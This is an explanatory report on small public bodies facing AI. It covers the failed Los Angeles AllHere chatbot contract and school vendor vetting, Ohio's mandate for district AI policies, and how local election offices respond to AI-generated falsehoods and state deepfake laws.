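In June 2023 the Los Angeles school board approved a contract with AllHere, a small Boston company whose earlier product sent text messages to students with attendance problems. The contract took effect on July 1 and was worth up to $6.2 million, according to Seshadri (2026). Its term was two years, with options to extend it to five. AllHere was to build a chatbot called Ed, which would use the district's records to answer questions such as what grade a child has in maths.

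The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, unveiled Ed on March 20, 2024, and said that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately. Far fewer seem to have done so. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports a later account that the trial involved a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents.

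In June 2024 AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district turned the chatbot off because AllHere had nobody to supervise it. By then the district had paid $3 million, which officials called appropriate for the work done, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024). AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September.

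In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she lied to AllHere's investors about its revenue, cash and customers. The charges do not concern the Los Angeles contract. She pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The two sides spent much of 2025 discussing how to resolve the case, and the court file showed no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026.

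On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, along with the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a sales consultant who had worked with AllHere. The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on June 21. Prosecutors have not charged Carvalho, who denies wrongdoing. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reports that they have not charged Kerr either. In August, *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* (Dale and Yu, 2026) reported that the board had planned to vote on firing him for cause.

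### Conduct and vetting

The public record leaves questions about how AllHere won the contract. Kerr, a longtime associate of Carvalho, called a meeting between AllHere and senior district staff for January 18, 2023, five months before the board voted. Keierleber and Moore saw the calendar invitation but could not confirm that the meeting took place. Kerr says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission, and her son, who worked for the company, says he pitched it to the district's leaders. Carvalho says he had no role in the choice and that AllHere won through competitive bidding. The search warrants were still sealed in March, and as of June officials had not disclosed the direction of the investigation.

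The lessons for other districts depend on the answers to these questions. If the selection was honest, the district's review missed or accepted serious risks, and better vetting questions might have helped. If officials had settled on AllHere before they compared the bids, such questions would not have changed the choice, and the useful protections would be disclosure of personal ties, several independent reviewers and published scores.

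The bid documents could help settle which it was. The news site The 74 asked for them in September 2024, along with the district's evaluation of AllHere. Seventeen months later, a district paralegal asked whether the reporters still wanted them. Carvalho had promised in July 2024 that a task force would examine the failure in about three months, but the district had published no findings by June 2026. The district's inspector general also opened an inquiry into AllHere's handling of student data, but the office's 2024 and 2025 reports to the board do not mention the company. Thousands of other districts could have learned from a public account of what went wrong.

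An FBI search does little by itself to prove wrongdoing. The FBI also investigated how the district awarded contracts under a 2013 plan to give every student an iPad, and that inquiry ended without charges (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*).

### What a review could have caught

The district says it ran a rigorous competition, considered three companies and saw no warning signs about AllHere's solvency, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. A stronger review before signing would have covered the company's finances, its handling of student data and the evidence that its product worked.

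AllHere's finances may have been the hardest of these to check. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says Smith-Griffin told potential investors in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. Prosecutors say investors and an outside accountant discovered the gap only by accident. If professional investors missed it, a school district reading the same statements probably would have too, though audited accounts would have been harder to fake.

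The company's customers were easier to check. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin falsely named the school systems of New York City and Atlanta as customers. They don't say she told Los Angeles this, but if she did, two phone calls would have exposed it. Spending records were also available. According to LA School Report, AllHere had received a single payment of $49,390 from the Brownsville district in Texas, so the Los Angeles contract was worth about 125 times as much. AllHere did have one large customer, the Miami-Dade district, which Carvalho had led until 2022. In October of that year, the district awarded it a three-year, $1.89 million contract for text messaging. A reference from Miami would have shown that AllHere could win and serve a big account, but not that it could connect a chatbot to the records of the country's second-largest district.

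That connection was the difficult part of the job. Michael Feldstein, an education technology analyst, guessed that it could cost ten times what AllHere was charging. He saw no evidence that the company had done such work before, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). The chatbot launched less than nine months after the contract began. Experts also told Education Week (2024) that the district had not clearly defined the problem it wanted the chatbot to solve. A buyer can notice a rushed timetable and a vague goal without AI expertise.

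Nobody could have inspected Ed's data handling before signing, because Ed didn't exist yet. In 2024, Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere, warned district officials that the chatbot put students' personal information into every prompt (the text sent to the AI model), even when the question didn't require it, according to Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*. If he was right, a reviewer could have found this before launch by asking to see the full prompts behind a few ordinary questions. Software built to order therefore needs a second review between signing and launch, and the contract must give the buyer the right to conduct it.

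There was no evidence that Ed helped students either, for the same reason. The district said that nothing on the market did what it wanted. A smaller first contract, for one function in a few schools, would have produced some evidence before the district committed millions.

A small district could do much of this itself. Its staff could usually call the vendor's other customers in an afternoon. They could also look up what those customers paid, ask for audited accounts and insist on a trial. They could withhold payment until each part worked and require the vendor to return and delete student data if it closed. They would struggle to judge the software's design or negotiate with a large vendor, and a lone technology coordinator might not know to ask about prompts. The district would need outside help with these tasks.

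Miami-Dade's losses show the value of payment terms. The district had paid AllHere about $1.6 million when the company failed and had held back only about $200,000, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. AllHere's chatbot there was working and had more than 3,000 users, so the district would not have predicted the loss by testing the product. Miami-Dade then barred AllHere from bidding for three years, which would have had little effect on a bankrupt company.

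### What size does not buy

Los Angeles had lawyers, a technology department and an inspector general, which most districts lack. It also had enough money to make a much bigger mistake. A rural district would never have commissioned its own chatbot and would more likely have bought a finished product that other schools were already using.

Large districts can also lose track of what they buy. In San Diego, the second-largest district in California, two school board members said they did not know the district had bought an AI tool that suggests grades for writing. The tool was part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin, which the board had approved unanimously, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). A teacher who used the tool said it saved her time but sometimes gave students the wrong grade.

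A vendor can change or withdraw a product after a district has approved it. Schools in Bend, Oregon, introduced a chatbot called Raina to classrooms in early 2026. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that its maker, MagicSchool, removed it from student accounts in January amid concerns that children could form unhealthy relationships with it. The removal gave the parents who had objected what they wanted, but school leaders then defended the bot.

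Los Angeles has since become much stricter. In September 2026 the district surprised its school board by announcing that it was now blocking all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). In November Google said that it would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The district was still reviewing the announcement that month, according to Yu's *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (2026). Few school districts have more bargaining power than Los Angeles, yet Google could still make a basic classroom tool conditional on accepting AI.

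### The ordinary burden

Most vetting in schools involves routine paperwork for modest products. A vendor must usually sign a data processing agreement, which limits how it may use student information, and fill in a security questionnaire. The district's legal, privacy and security staff, if it has them, then review the answers. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a two-phase review in Allentown, Pennsylvania, which requires that the district own all chat logs and that vendors never train AI models on student data. Allentown's superintendent said that her district had built the capacity to do this but that decisions still fell entirely on each district.

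The number of products makes vetting much harder. Districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, according to a report by Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas. Students and teachers used only four of them on average. The count comes from records of tools opened through Canvas by more than 12.6 million users. Instructure sells a platform that could replace some of those tools, so it benefits if districts think they have too many. A few large districts may also have pulled up the average.

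Even so, a district with a third as many tools would need 6,002 hours, or nearly three staff-years, to review all 3,001 at two hours each. It would also have to review many of them again whenever the vendor added AI. A district can't review just four tools either, because different teachers use different ones. It would do better to find out which tools people open, block the rest, and focus on the opened tools that hold sensitive data. Chicago's schools began blocking unapproved AI products from their network in December 2025.

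Checklists help buyers decide what to ask. The Southern Regional Education Board, a group of 16 states that advises on school policy, published one in 2025 for buying and evaluating AI in schools. Leslie Eaves, who co-led the board's AI commission, says adults should test a tool before students use it. As with the AI FactSheet, though, each buyer still has to get the answers and judge them.

### One privacy agreement for many districts

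Privacy terms are the part of vetting that districts have pooled most successfully. Nearly every district in a state needs the same legal promises from a vendor, so districts have little reason to negotiate them separately. The California Student Privacy Alliance has drafted a standard agreement that commits vendors to the state's student privacy laws.

When a district wants an app, such as one for reading, it signs the standard agreement with the vendor, which lists the student data that the app collects. The vendor can also sign an attached offer that extends the same terms to other districts in the state. The alliance then lists the vendor in a searchable database. When a second district wants the app, an employee finds the vendor there, signs the offer and sends the vendor a copy, which creates a binding privacy agreement without any negotiation.

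If 100 districts each use the same 50 products, separate deals would require 5,000 negotiations. The common agreement reduces that to 50, plus a signature for each district that joins. It also saves vendors work, which gives them an incentive to take part that the FactSheet doesn't offer. The agreement binds the vendor, whereas a FactSheet on its own is only a description.

The California alliance belongs to the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a national network run by the nonprofit Access 4 Learning Community. The consortium has alliances in more than half the states and publishes a national version of the agreement, to which each state can add terms for its own laws. Districts that belong to an alliance do not necessarily use the agreement for every product.

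A signed agreement doesn't guarantee that a vendor will follow it, and a district can't enforce a privacy term if it never learns of the breach. Whiteley's complaint in Los Angeles was about what the software did with the data. Districts that join an agreement later also need to check that its list of data still matches the product. If the reading app has added an AI tutor since the first district signed, it may now be collecting children's conversations.

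A privacy agreement also does not settle whether a district should use a product at all. Students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have filed federal lawsuits over school districts' use of Gaggle, software that scans activity on school accounts and devices for signs of danger. They argue that the monitoring violates their constitutional rights. Sequeira, writing in August 2026, reports no ruling in either case. Public schools are government bodies, so the Constitution limits how they may search students. The monitoring could therefore be unlawful even if Gaggle kept every promise about storing data. A small district is unlikely to resolve that question alone. It would need advice from its state or a court ruling, and a ruling by one trial court would not bind courts elsewhere.

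The common agreement also leaves out accuracy, bias and whether students learn more. The San Diego grading tool could have met every privacy term and still given wrong grades. To find out whether a product helps, a district has to try it. Sumner County, Tennessee, tested an AI reading tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it. Trying a tool in half the classrooms leaves the other half for comparison, and even a small district can do this. But a district with three sixth-grade classes could easily credit the product for gains that came from a good teacher, so several districts would have to combine their results to be reasonably sure.

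Bias can be even harder for a single school to establish. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who was testing an AI tool that unfairly penalised or misread students still learning English. The students spotted the problem, and the teacher turned it into a lesson on algorithmic bias. Mak's account does not name the tool, so a district considering the same product could not learn of the problem from it.

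## Ohio's rule that every school district must have an AI policy

Districts also need rules for how staff and students use AI, including free tools that no one at the district has vetted. Most states let each district decide whether to write any. Ohio's 2025 budget, House Bill 96, requires every public school district, STEM school and community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026. Local news reports call Ohio the first state with such a rule, while Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) calls it one of the first.

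### What the law requires

The law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), is two paragraphs long. The first required the state's Department of Education and Workforce to write, by the end of 2025, a model policy on appropriate use of AI by students and staff. A model policy is a text that a higher authority offers local bodies to adopt or adapt. The second paragraph required schools to adopt "a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" and allowed them to use the department's.

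The law sets no minimum content for that policy. A board could comply with a single page that bans AI or allows any use of it. The law does not require districts to send their policies to the state, and it neither appoints anyone to check them nor sets a penalty for having none.

The final law gives the department no power to collect data on schools' use of AI, though the department may have other powers to ask for it. The governor's draft budget included such a power, the House removed it, the Senate restored it and the final version left it out, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Main Operating Appropriations Bill H.B. 96*, which compares the versions side by side. The Commission's short amendment *Artificial intelligence policies* made the last deletion. The Dayton Daily News nevertheless reported that the legislature had told the department to collect the data.

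The AI provision is also a small unfunded mandate. The Commission's comparison notes that it may raise schools' administrative costs and lists no funds to cover them. The budget set aside up to $6.3 million a year for regional information technology centres, which provide shared computer services to schools, but that money supports the centres' general work and the quality of the data that schools send to the state.

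### What the model policy settles

The department released its model policy on December 30, 2025, six months before the deadline. Districts could adopt it as written or customise it (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025). The document, *AI in Education* (2025), has ten short sections, and a board that copies it still has a good deal to decide.

| Topic | What the model settles | What it leaves to the district |
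|---|---|---|
| Unapproved AI tools | Nobody may use them | Which tools to approve, and who decides |
| Vetting | Tools must meet "rigorous standards" for encryption, access control and data use | What those standards are, and who tests against them |
| Schoolwork | AI-generated work must not replace a student's own | When AI is acceptable, which teachers decide by assignment |
| Suspected cheating | Students must cite AI and not pass off its work as theirs | How to investigate, and what counts as evidence |
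| Special education | Special education staff should have a place in an AI workgroup | Almost everything else |
| Review | The district should review the policy "often" | When, and who does it |

The most definite rule is the ban on unapproved tools, which works only if the district has a list of approved tools and someone vets each one. A related rule, that no assignment may require a tool the district cannot provide, protects students whose families can't pay for a chatbot subscription.

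Ohio's model policy gives districts little help with evaluating vendors' AI products. In 2024, a coalition of Ohio educators, businesses and officials recommended that local policies outline a process for doing this. The model policy instead lists criteria (privacy, security, teaching goals, accessibility and cost) and refers districts to their existing purchasing rules, most of which were not written with AI in mind. Accuracy is not a listed criterion, so a tool that marks essays wrongly could pass unless a reviewer counts accuracy as part of the teaching goals.

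Some parts of the model policy commit a district to further work. One clause tells the district to specify procedures for investigating suspected misuse, so a board that copies it commits itself to writing another document. Another calls for a standing workgroup of teachers, board members, students and outside representatives. If ten people met for two hours four times a year, the meetings would take 80 person-hours a year, not counting time spent reviewing products. A large district could easily absorb this, but in a small one the same technology coordinator might have to attend the meetings, vet the tools and repair the printers.

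Ohio's model policy covers staff as well as students, which many local policies don't. Its rule on approved tools applies to everyone, so teachers aren't allowed to paste a pupil's records into a personal chatbot account. Federal and Ohio privacy laws already restrict that, but teachers are more likely to see the rule in the policy.

### Special education and cheating

*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the law firm KJK, identifies special education as the largest gap in the state's text. KJK sells advice on AI policies, so it gains if districts think the text is inadequate. But the analysis accurately describes what the text omits, and the case it relies on binds Ohio's federal courts.

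*William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025) concerned a dyslexic student in Tennessee who graduated with a 3.4 grade average although he could not read. To write a paper, he dictated a topic into speech-to-text software, pasted the result into an AI program such as ChatGPT, and ran the output through Grammarly, a writing checker. The federal appeals court that covers both Tennessee and Ohio held that his school system had denied him the education that federal law guarantees to students with disabilities. The AI tools were among several accommodations that together had hidden his difficulty without teaching him to read.

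A district could follow Ohio's model exactly and still repeat that mistake. The model's rule that AI must not replace a student's own work should help, but staff may assume it doesn't apply to an accommodation the school has approved. Federal law leaves the choice of tools for a particular child to the team that writes the child's individual education plan, so a district-wide policy can't make that choice. It could still require the team to record why it chose an AI tool and to measure whether the child's own reading and writing were improving. KJK recommends that teams be able to show both, and a board could add the requirement in a sentence or two.

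In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Education's civil rights office issued guidance on how AI in schools could lead to discrimination, including when staff use it to draft plans for students with disabilities. The department has since rescinded that guidance. The underlying laws remain, but small districts now have to work out for themselves how they apply.

The model policy doesn't mention AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. KJK cites a Stanford-led study from 2023 in which detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3 percent of English essays by non-native writers. Detectors and chatbots have changed since then, so the figure may not hold for current products. But a district that bought a detector without testing it would not know its error rate, and the model policy would not stop a school from punishing a student based only on a detector's score. Chalkbeat's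 *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026) reports that teachers in many states are dealing with AI cheating without adequate support.

### After the deadline

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Ohio districts adopted a policy on time, or how many copied the state's. The evidence comes from individual districts, and those that reporters covered took very different approaches.

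Columbus, the state's largest district with 46,000 students, adopted a policy on March 31, 2026. The policy made Microsoft's Copilot the district's main AI service and did not authorise consumer ChatGPT for anything involving student data, according to KJK. Mad River, a district near Dayton, spent about three years on its policy. Its superintendent told a local broadcaster in August that staff had written a "playbook" in three sessions with the county's educational service centre, a regional agency that works with several districts. The playbook lists approved tools and good and bad uses of AI, according to WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools*.

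In June, nine days before the deadline, the technology director of Beaver Local, a district in eastern Ohio, was still developing policies with ACCESS, a regional technology cooperative for schools (Morning Journal, *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity*, 2026). In September, *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) reported that each district was carrying out the requirement in its own way.

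These accounts probably make the state as a whole look better than it is. A superintendent who spent three years on a playbook is happy to discuss it with reporters, while one whose board passed the state's text without discussion has little to tell them, and one whose board passed nothing has a reason to avoid the subject.

The law sets no penalty for a school board that fails to adopt a policy. A resident could perhaps ask a court to order the board to act, but the board could then comply by adopting the state's model policy within a meeting or two. Embarrassment is more likely to push a board to act, for example if a parent asks to see the policy during a dispute over cheating and there isn't one.

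Without a count of the districts that complied, no one can test the main argument for a mandate, which is that it reaches every district. The state also can't direct help to the districts that have no policy, or to those that copied the model policy and may struggle to apply it. Ohio's experience could also have shown other states what to expect from similar laws. According to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills* (2026), new laws in Idaho and Maryland require districts to adopt policies that align with state guidance.

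A researcher could estimate how many Ohio districts and schools copied the model policy in about 50 hours. Ohio school boards must vote on policies in open session, so the texts should be public. The researcher could draw 100 districts and schools at random and spend half an hour on each, finding its policy and comparing it with the model. This would give the share that copied the model to within about 10 percentage points. Some policies would be hard to find online, so the researcher would have to call those schools before recording them as having none. A policy that differs from the model isn't necessarily the district's own work, because the Ohio School Boards Association and commercial policy services also offer ready-written texts.

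### States that only advise

Ohio began with advice, publishing an AI toolkit for schools in February 2024. That November, its coalition recommended that every district adopt an AI policy. After the 2025 budget passed, the Dayton Daily News reviewed school board policies in its area and found that at least eight districts had an AI policy but many did not. Dayton's district had none, though it had just authorised the purchase of AI tools for a new alternative school.

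Christopher Lockhart, the chief information officer of Columbus's schools, says in Tech & Learning's *Ohio is the first state to mandate school districts have a formal AI policy* that before the mandate the state had provided good resources but had never told schools that "you have to do something". Montana has relied on voluntary standard wording, which its school boards association released in the autumn of 2025. By June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to use, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026).

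The broadest evidence on advisory guidance comes from Britten (2026), in *Study*, who coded the AI policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. Of these, 63 percent were in states whose education departments had published AI guidance, but only 15.6 percent cited state guidance in their policies. Britten concludes that guidance often fails to reach local policy.

The gap is smaller than it looks from those two figures, because the 15.6 percent is a share of all 122 districts and schools. That is 19 of them, and about 77 of the 122 were in states with guidance. If all 19 were among those 77, about a quarter of the places with state guidance cited it. Citation is also an imperfect sign of use, because a district might copy whole paragraphs from its state's document without mentioning the source, or cite the document and ignore it.

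Britten describes the sample as structured, not as a picture of every American district. It mixes whole districts with single schools and averages about three per state, so a state's average may reflect only a few places. The coding relied on public documents, which show what a policy contains but not whether anyone follows it.

Britten's five-level scale also measures how far a policy encourages AI, not how well it controls the risks. Level 1 is active promotion and Level 5 is a ban. The largest group, 44.3 percent, was at Level 3, where students may use AI only when their teacher allows it. Allowing only vetted tools is one feature of Level 4, which Britten labels restrictive. Ohio's model has the same rule, so a district that enforced it strictly might score as more backward than one that let teachers choose any chatbot.

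Britten writes that local policy follows once guidance becomes a legal duty, but gives no figures comparing states with and without such a duty. The study appeared on July 13, 2026, less than two weeks after Ohio's deadline, so it could have captured little of the effect there. A law requiring policies can be expected to produce more of them, but it is harder to find out whether teachers and students then behave differently.

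About 65 percent of the local policies in the study were mainly for students, and just one was mainly for staff. But Britten reports that most of the districts her team worked with over the past year had faced greater risks from adults than from students. For example, staff had uploaded copyrighted teaching materials to personal chatbot accounts and shared special education records without removing students' names and details. A template that covers staff, as Ohio's does, could therefore improve on what many districts would write themselves.

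### The means to apply a policy

Teachers can't follow an AI policy that no one has explained to them, and training was uneven before Ohio's law took effect. The research organisation RAND found that the share of American districts training teachers on AI rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2024, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. In the fall of 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty ones. Nearly all the district leaders surveyed said the training was optional.

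These figures are two years old, and the overall share has probably risen. Based on districts' plans for fall 2025, RAND expected the gap between richer and poorer districts to remain. About 85 percent of teachers used AI during the 2024–25 school year, but only around half had received any training or information on it from their schools, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology survey reported in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

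Ohio's model policy commits a district to building AI literacy for all its educators. In the fall of 2024, about a third of low-poverty American districts and three-fifths of high-poverty ones had not trained any educators in AI. If every district had adopted Ohio's model then, these districts would have immediately failed to meet its commitment, but a state that checked only for a document would have recorded them as compliant. Regulators of small water systems have long faced the same problem of compliance that exists only on paper.

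There is still a good case for a mandate with a template. One department writes the text once, and even a district with no lawyer can adopt usable rules on privacy, cheating and staff conduct with just a board vote. The deadline makes boards discuss a subject that many had put off. The mandate costs the state very little, so a modest benefit would justify it.

The objection is that the mandate helps districts write rules, the oversight task that takes the fewest resources, but adds nothing to their capacity for the other tasks. In a district with no one to vet AI tools, the ban on unapproved ones leaves teachers to go without AI or break the rule, and many would probably break it. The school board would also have adopted standards it doesn't meet, which could count against it if a parent sued over a leak of student data.

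Both Mad River and Beaver Local turned to regional agencies for help with their policies, and those agencies also seem the best place to pool the vetting of AI tools. AIOHIOED's *Policy Guidance*, a website for Ohio educators, already gathers the state's model policy alongside teaching materials. An educational service centre or technology cooperative could go further by testing the tools its districts use most and publishing a list from which each board could approve tools. The state would have to pay for the staff.

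Ohio could also ask each district to submit a link to its policy and its list of approved tools once a year. That would take a clerk a few minutes and would produce the missing count. It would also let a district of 800 students see which tools Columbus had approved.

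## Election offices and AI-generated falsehoods

Election offices have to deal with whatever AI-generated falsehoods strangers make and post, whereas a school board can decide which AI tools its teachers use. Someone might clone the county clerk's voice to tell voters to stay home, or fake a notice that sends them to the wrong polling place.

States leave much of the work of answering such fakes to local election offices. In Illinois, 102 county clerks and six municipal commissions run elections, and the state board only advises them, according to Capitol News Illinois. Many of the country's roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions are small towns where one or two people do all the election work, often alongside other duties.

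### From a fake to a correction

An election office has to spot a fake, confirm that it is false, correct it while voters can still act on the correction, and refer it to someone with legal power. An office with one or two people can usually confirm a fake and refer it, but it will miss some and can rarely correct one fast enough by itself.

One well-documented case that went through all four steps occurred in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in October 2024, though AI probably had no part in it. A video on X appeared to show someone ripping up mail ballots marked for Donald Trump and keeping those for Kamala Harris. U.S. officials said Russia had created and spread it, according to Michigan Public's *Voting officials face an 'uphill battle' to fight election lies* (2024). Experts who spoke to the fact-checking site PolitiFact saw no signs of AI generation. An election office would have to take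 much the same steps against an AI-made video.

Small offices don't have staff to watch social media, so they mostly hear about a fake when a voter, reporter or party official calls. They are likely to hear about a shocking video that everyone is arguing about, but they can easily miss a plausible false notice. A voter who believes that her polling place has moved has no reason to call and check, so the office may learn of the notice only when people turn up at the wrong building.

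Wrong answers from chatbots are even harder to spot, because each appears in one person's private conversation. In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned that chatbots can give incorrect poll locations, deadlines and voting requirements (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing*, 2026). A clerk could test for this in an hour or two by asking each of five popular chatbots ten questions about her town, but only the company behind a chatbot could fix a wrong answer.

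Local staff are at their best when confirming that a video is fake. In the Bucks County video, the envelopes were the wrong shade of green, the paper was of a different quality, the return address was missing and the person on screen matched no employee, according to a statement by the county's Republican committee in Central Bucks News. Fortune (2024) pointed to another clue, that Pennsylvania officials may not begin processing mail ballots until 7 a.m. on Election Day. Anyone who orders the envelopes and knows the rules could have seen these problems without software.

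Software and careful viewing are less dependable. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an AI-made ad that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place and noted that detection tools make errors. It also listed visual clues, such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag, but better video generators will probably stop leaving them. Local clues can also disappear once people know about them. The Bucks County district attorney's office refused to say what was wrong with the ballots for fear of inspiring copycats, while the Republican committee's statement listed errors that a forger could fix.

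Local knowledge also helps less when a fake shows no particular place, because a clerk can say only that the event did not happen in her town. In September 2026, an AI-made video showed masked police officers walking around a polling station and looking at how people voted. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) found no credible evidence that this had happened anywhere.

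Suppose a robocall on the evening before an election falsely tells 2,000 voters that their polling place has moved. Two employees phoning all of them, at two minutes a call, would need about 33 hours each. The office therefore needs to arrange beforehand a way to reach everyone at once, such as local radio, the sheriff's text alerts or the state election office. iNFOnews.ca's *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots* describes how officials prepared for 2024 by rehearsing worst cases, publishing fact checks in advance and opening their offices for tours. A tiny office can manage a page of facts and a list of phone numbers, but probably not the rehearsals unless the county or state runs them.

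Bucks County also had unusual help. Local Republicans, whose voters were the most likely to believe the video, called it fake, as did America PAC, the group Elon Musk set up to support Trump. The X user who had made the video popular deleted the post. A clerk can't count on such help, but she can call both party chairs before publishing a correction.

An election office can make a referral by phone, but the result depends on the agency that receives it. Bucks County has more than 600,000 people and a prosecutor's office with its own spokesperson. There, the borough police and the district attorney investigated, concluded that the video was fabricated and contacted the FBI, which set out to find its source.

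Finding a foreign source has since become harder. The Justice Department has disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, and the director of national intelligence has dissolved a similar centre, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026), given to a congressional forum. Local police could still show that a video was fake, but the county would be less likely to find out who made it.

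### What election officials said they lacked

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence on how these offices see the problem. The Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University that campaigns on voting rights, emailed 8,760 local officials between January 27 and February 26, and 834 (9.5 percent) replied. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size. The 3-point margin of error accounts for chance but not for differences between the officials who replied and those who didn't. For example, an official who has received threats may be more likely to reply, and a clerk who is also the town's tax collector may never open the email.

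Of those who replied, 63 percent were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74 percent had the same concern about false information online in general. The greater concern about false information in general seems right, since the staged video in Bucks County spread a falsehood without AI.

The survey also found that 46 percent wanted government guidance on using AI in election administration, up from 31 percent in 2024. The question was about the offices' own use of AI, though the result is sometimes read as a request for help against deepfakes. That use had grown from 5 percent of officials in 2024 to 16 percent, mostly to draft social media posts and make graphics. This growth could make fakes slightly harder to spot, because voters who get used to AI-made graphics from the county lose one reason to doubt a false notice. A better sign of demand for help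 is that 83 percent said guidance on emerging security threats would be beneficial.

Three-quarters of election officials surveyed by the Brennan Center said their state or local government had given them no additional resources to address federal cuts to election security. The cuts mainly affected cybersecurity services, but officials also lost briefings on foreign interference. Only 6 percent said the state and local response had fully made up for the losses, according to Norden, a vice president of the Center. The Center wants more public money for election offices, so it has an interest in these results, though the questions were fairly plain.

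Election officials were better prepared to refer suspected fakes than to analyze them. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 80 percent planned to coordinate with law enforcement before the midterms and 54 percent with state or local IT agencies. Police contacts also matter for officials' safety. Thirty-two percent had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, and a fake showing a named clerk destroying ballots could put her in danger before anyone corrected it.

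### State laws on election deepfakes

By 2025, more than half the states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Some ban deceptive content for a set period before the vote, and others only require a label. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the many ads that do not disclose their use of AI. No federal rule fills the gaps, and Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that some campaigns voluntarily disclose their use of AI.

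The laws mostly protect candidates. Texas makes it a Class A misdemeanor to publish a political deepfake within 30 days of an election, and defines a deepfake as a video that appears to show a real person doing something that did not occur. A cloned voice on the phone falls outside that definition, as would the video of masked police if the officers were invented. A prosecutor has to bring the case. For the November 2026 election, the 30 days began on October 4, but one group's AI-made attack ads had already drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, according to PolitiFact. Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told the site that by the time the ban applies "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".

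States differ on who can bring a complaint about a deepfake. In Minnesota, the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted or an injured candidate can ask a court to stop one. The law does not list election offices. A clerk whose face or voice appeared in a fake could sue as the person depicted, but for most small offices the realistic course would be to persuade the county attorney to act.

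A 2024 California law let election officials seek court orders against fakes of candidates, election workers, ballots and voting machines. A companion law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody campaign video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge held that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and that the other law violated the First Amendment by restricting too much protected speech, including parody. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. A federal appeals court declined to block that law for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

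States have firmer legal ground for banning lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such laws need not mention AI, and they would cover most of the falsehoods that clerks fear. New Hampshire used one to prosecute the political consultant behind robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the state's January 2024 primary. A jury acquitted him in 2025, although the Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million. Both the fine and the verdict came too late to reach voters before the primary.

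### The November 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes that total from the journalism institute Poynter and puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group found $137 million of spending through October 11 on 220 videos made at least partly with AI, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. The true total is probably higher, because researchers can count only the ads they recognise as AI-made.

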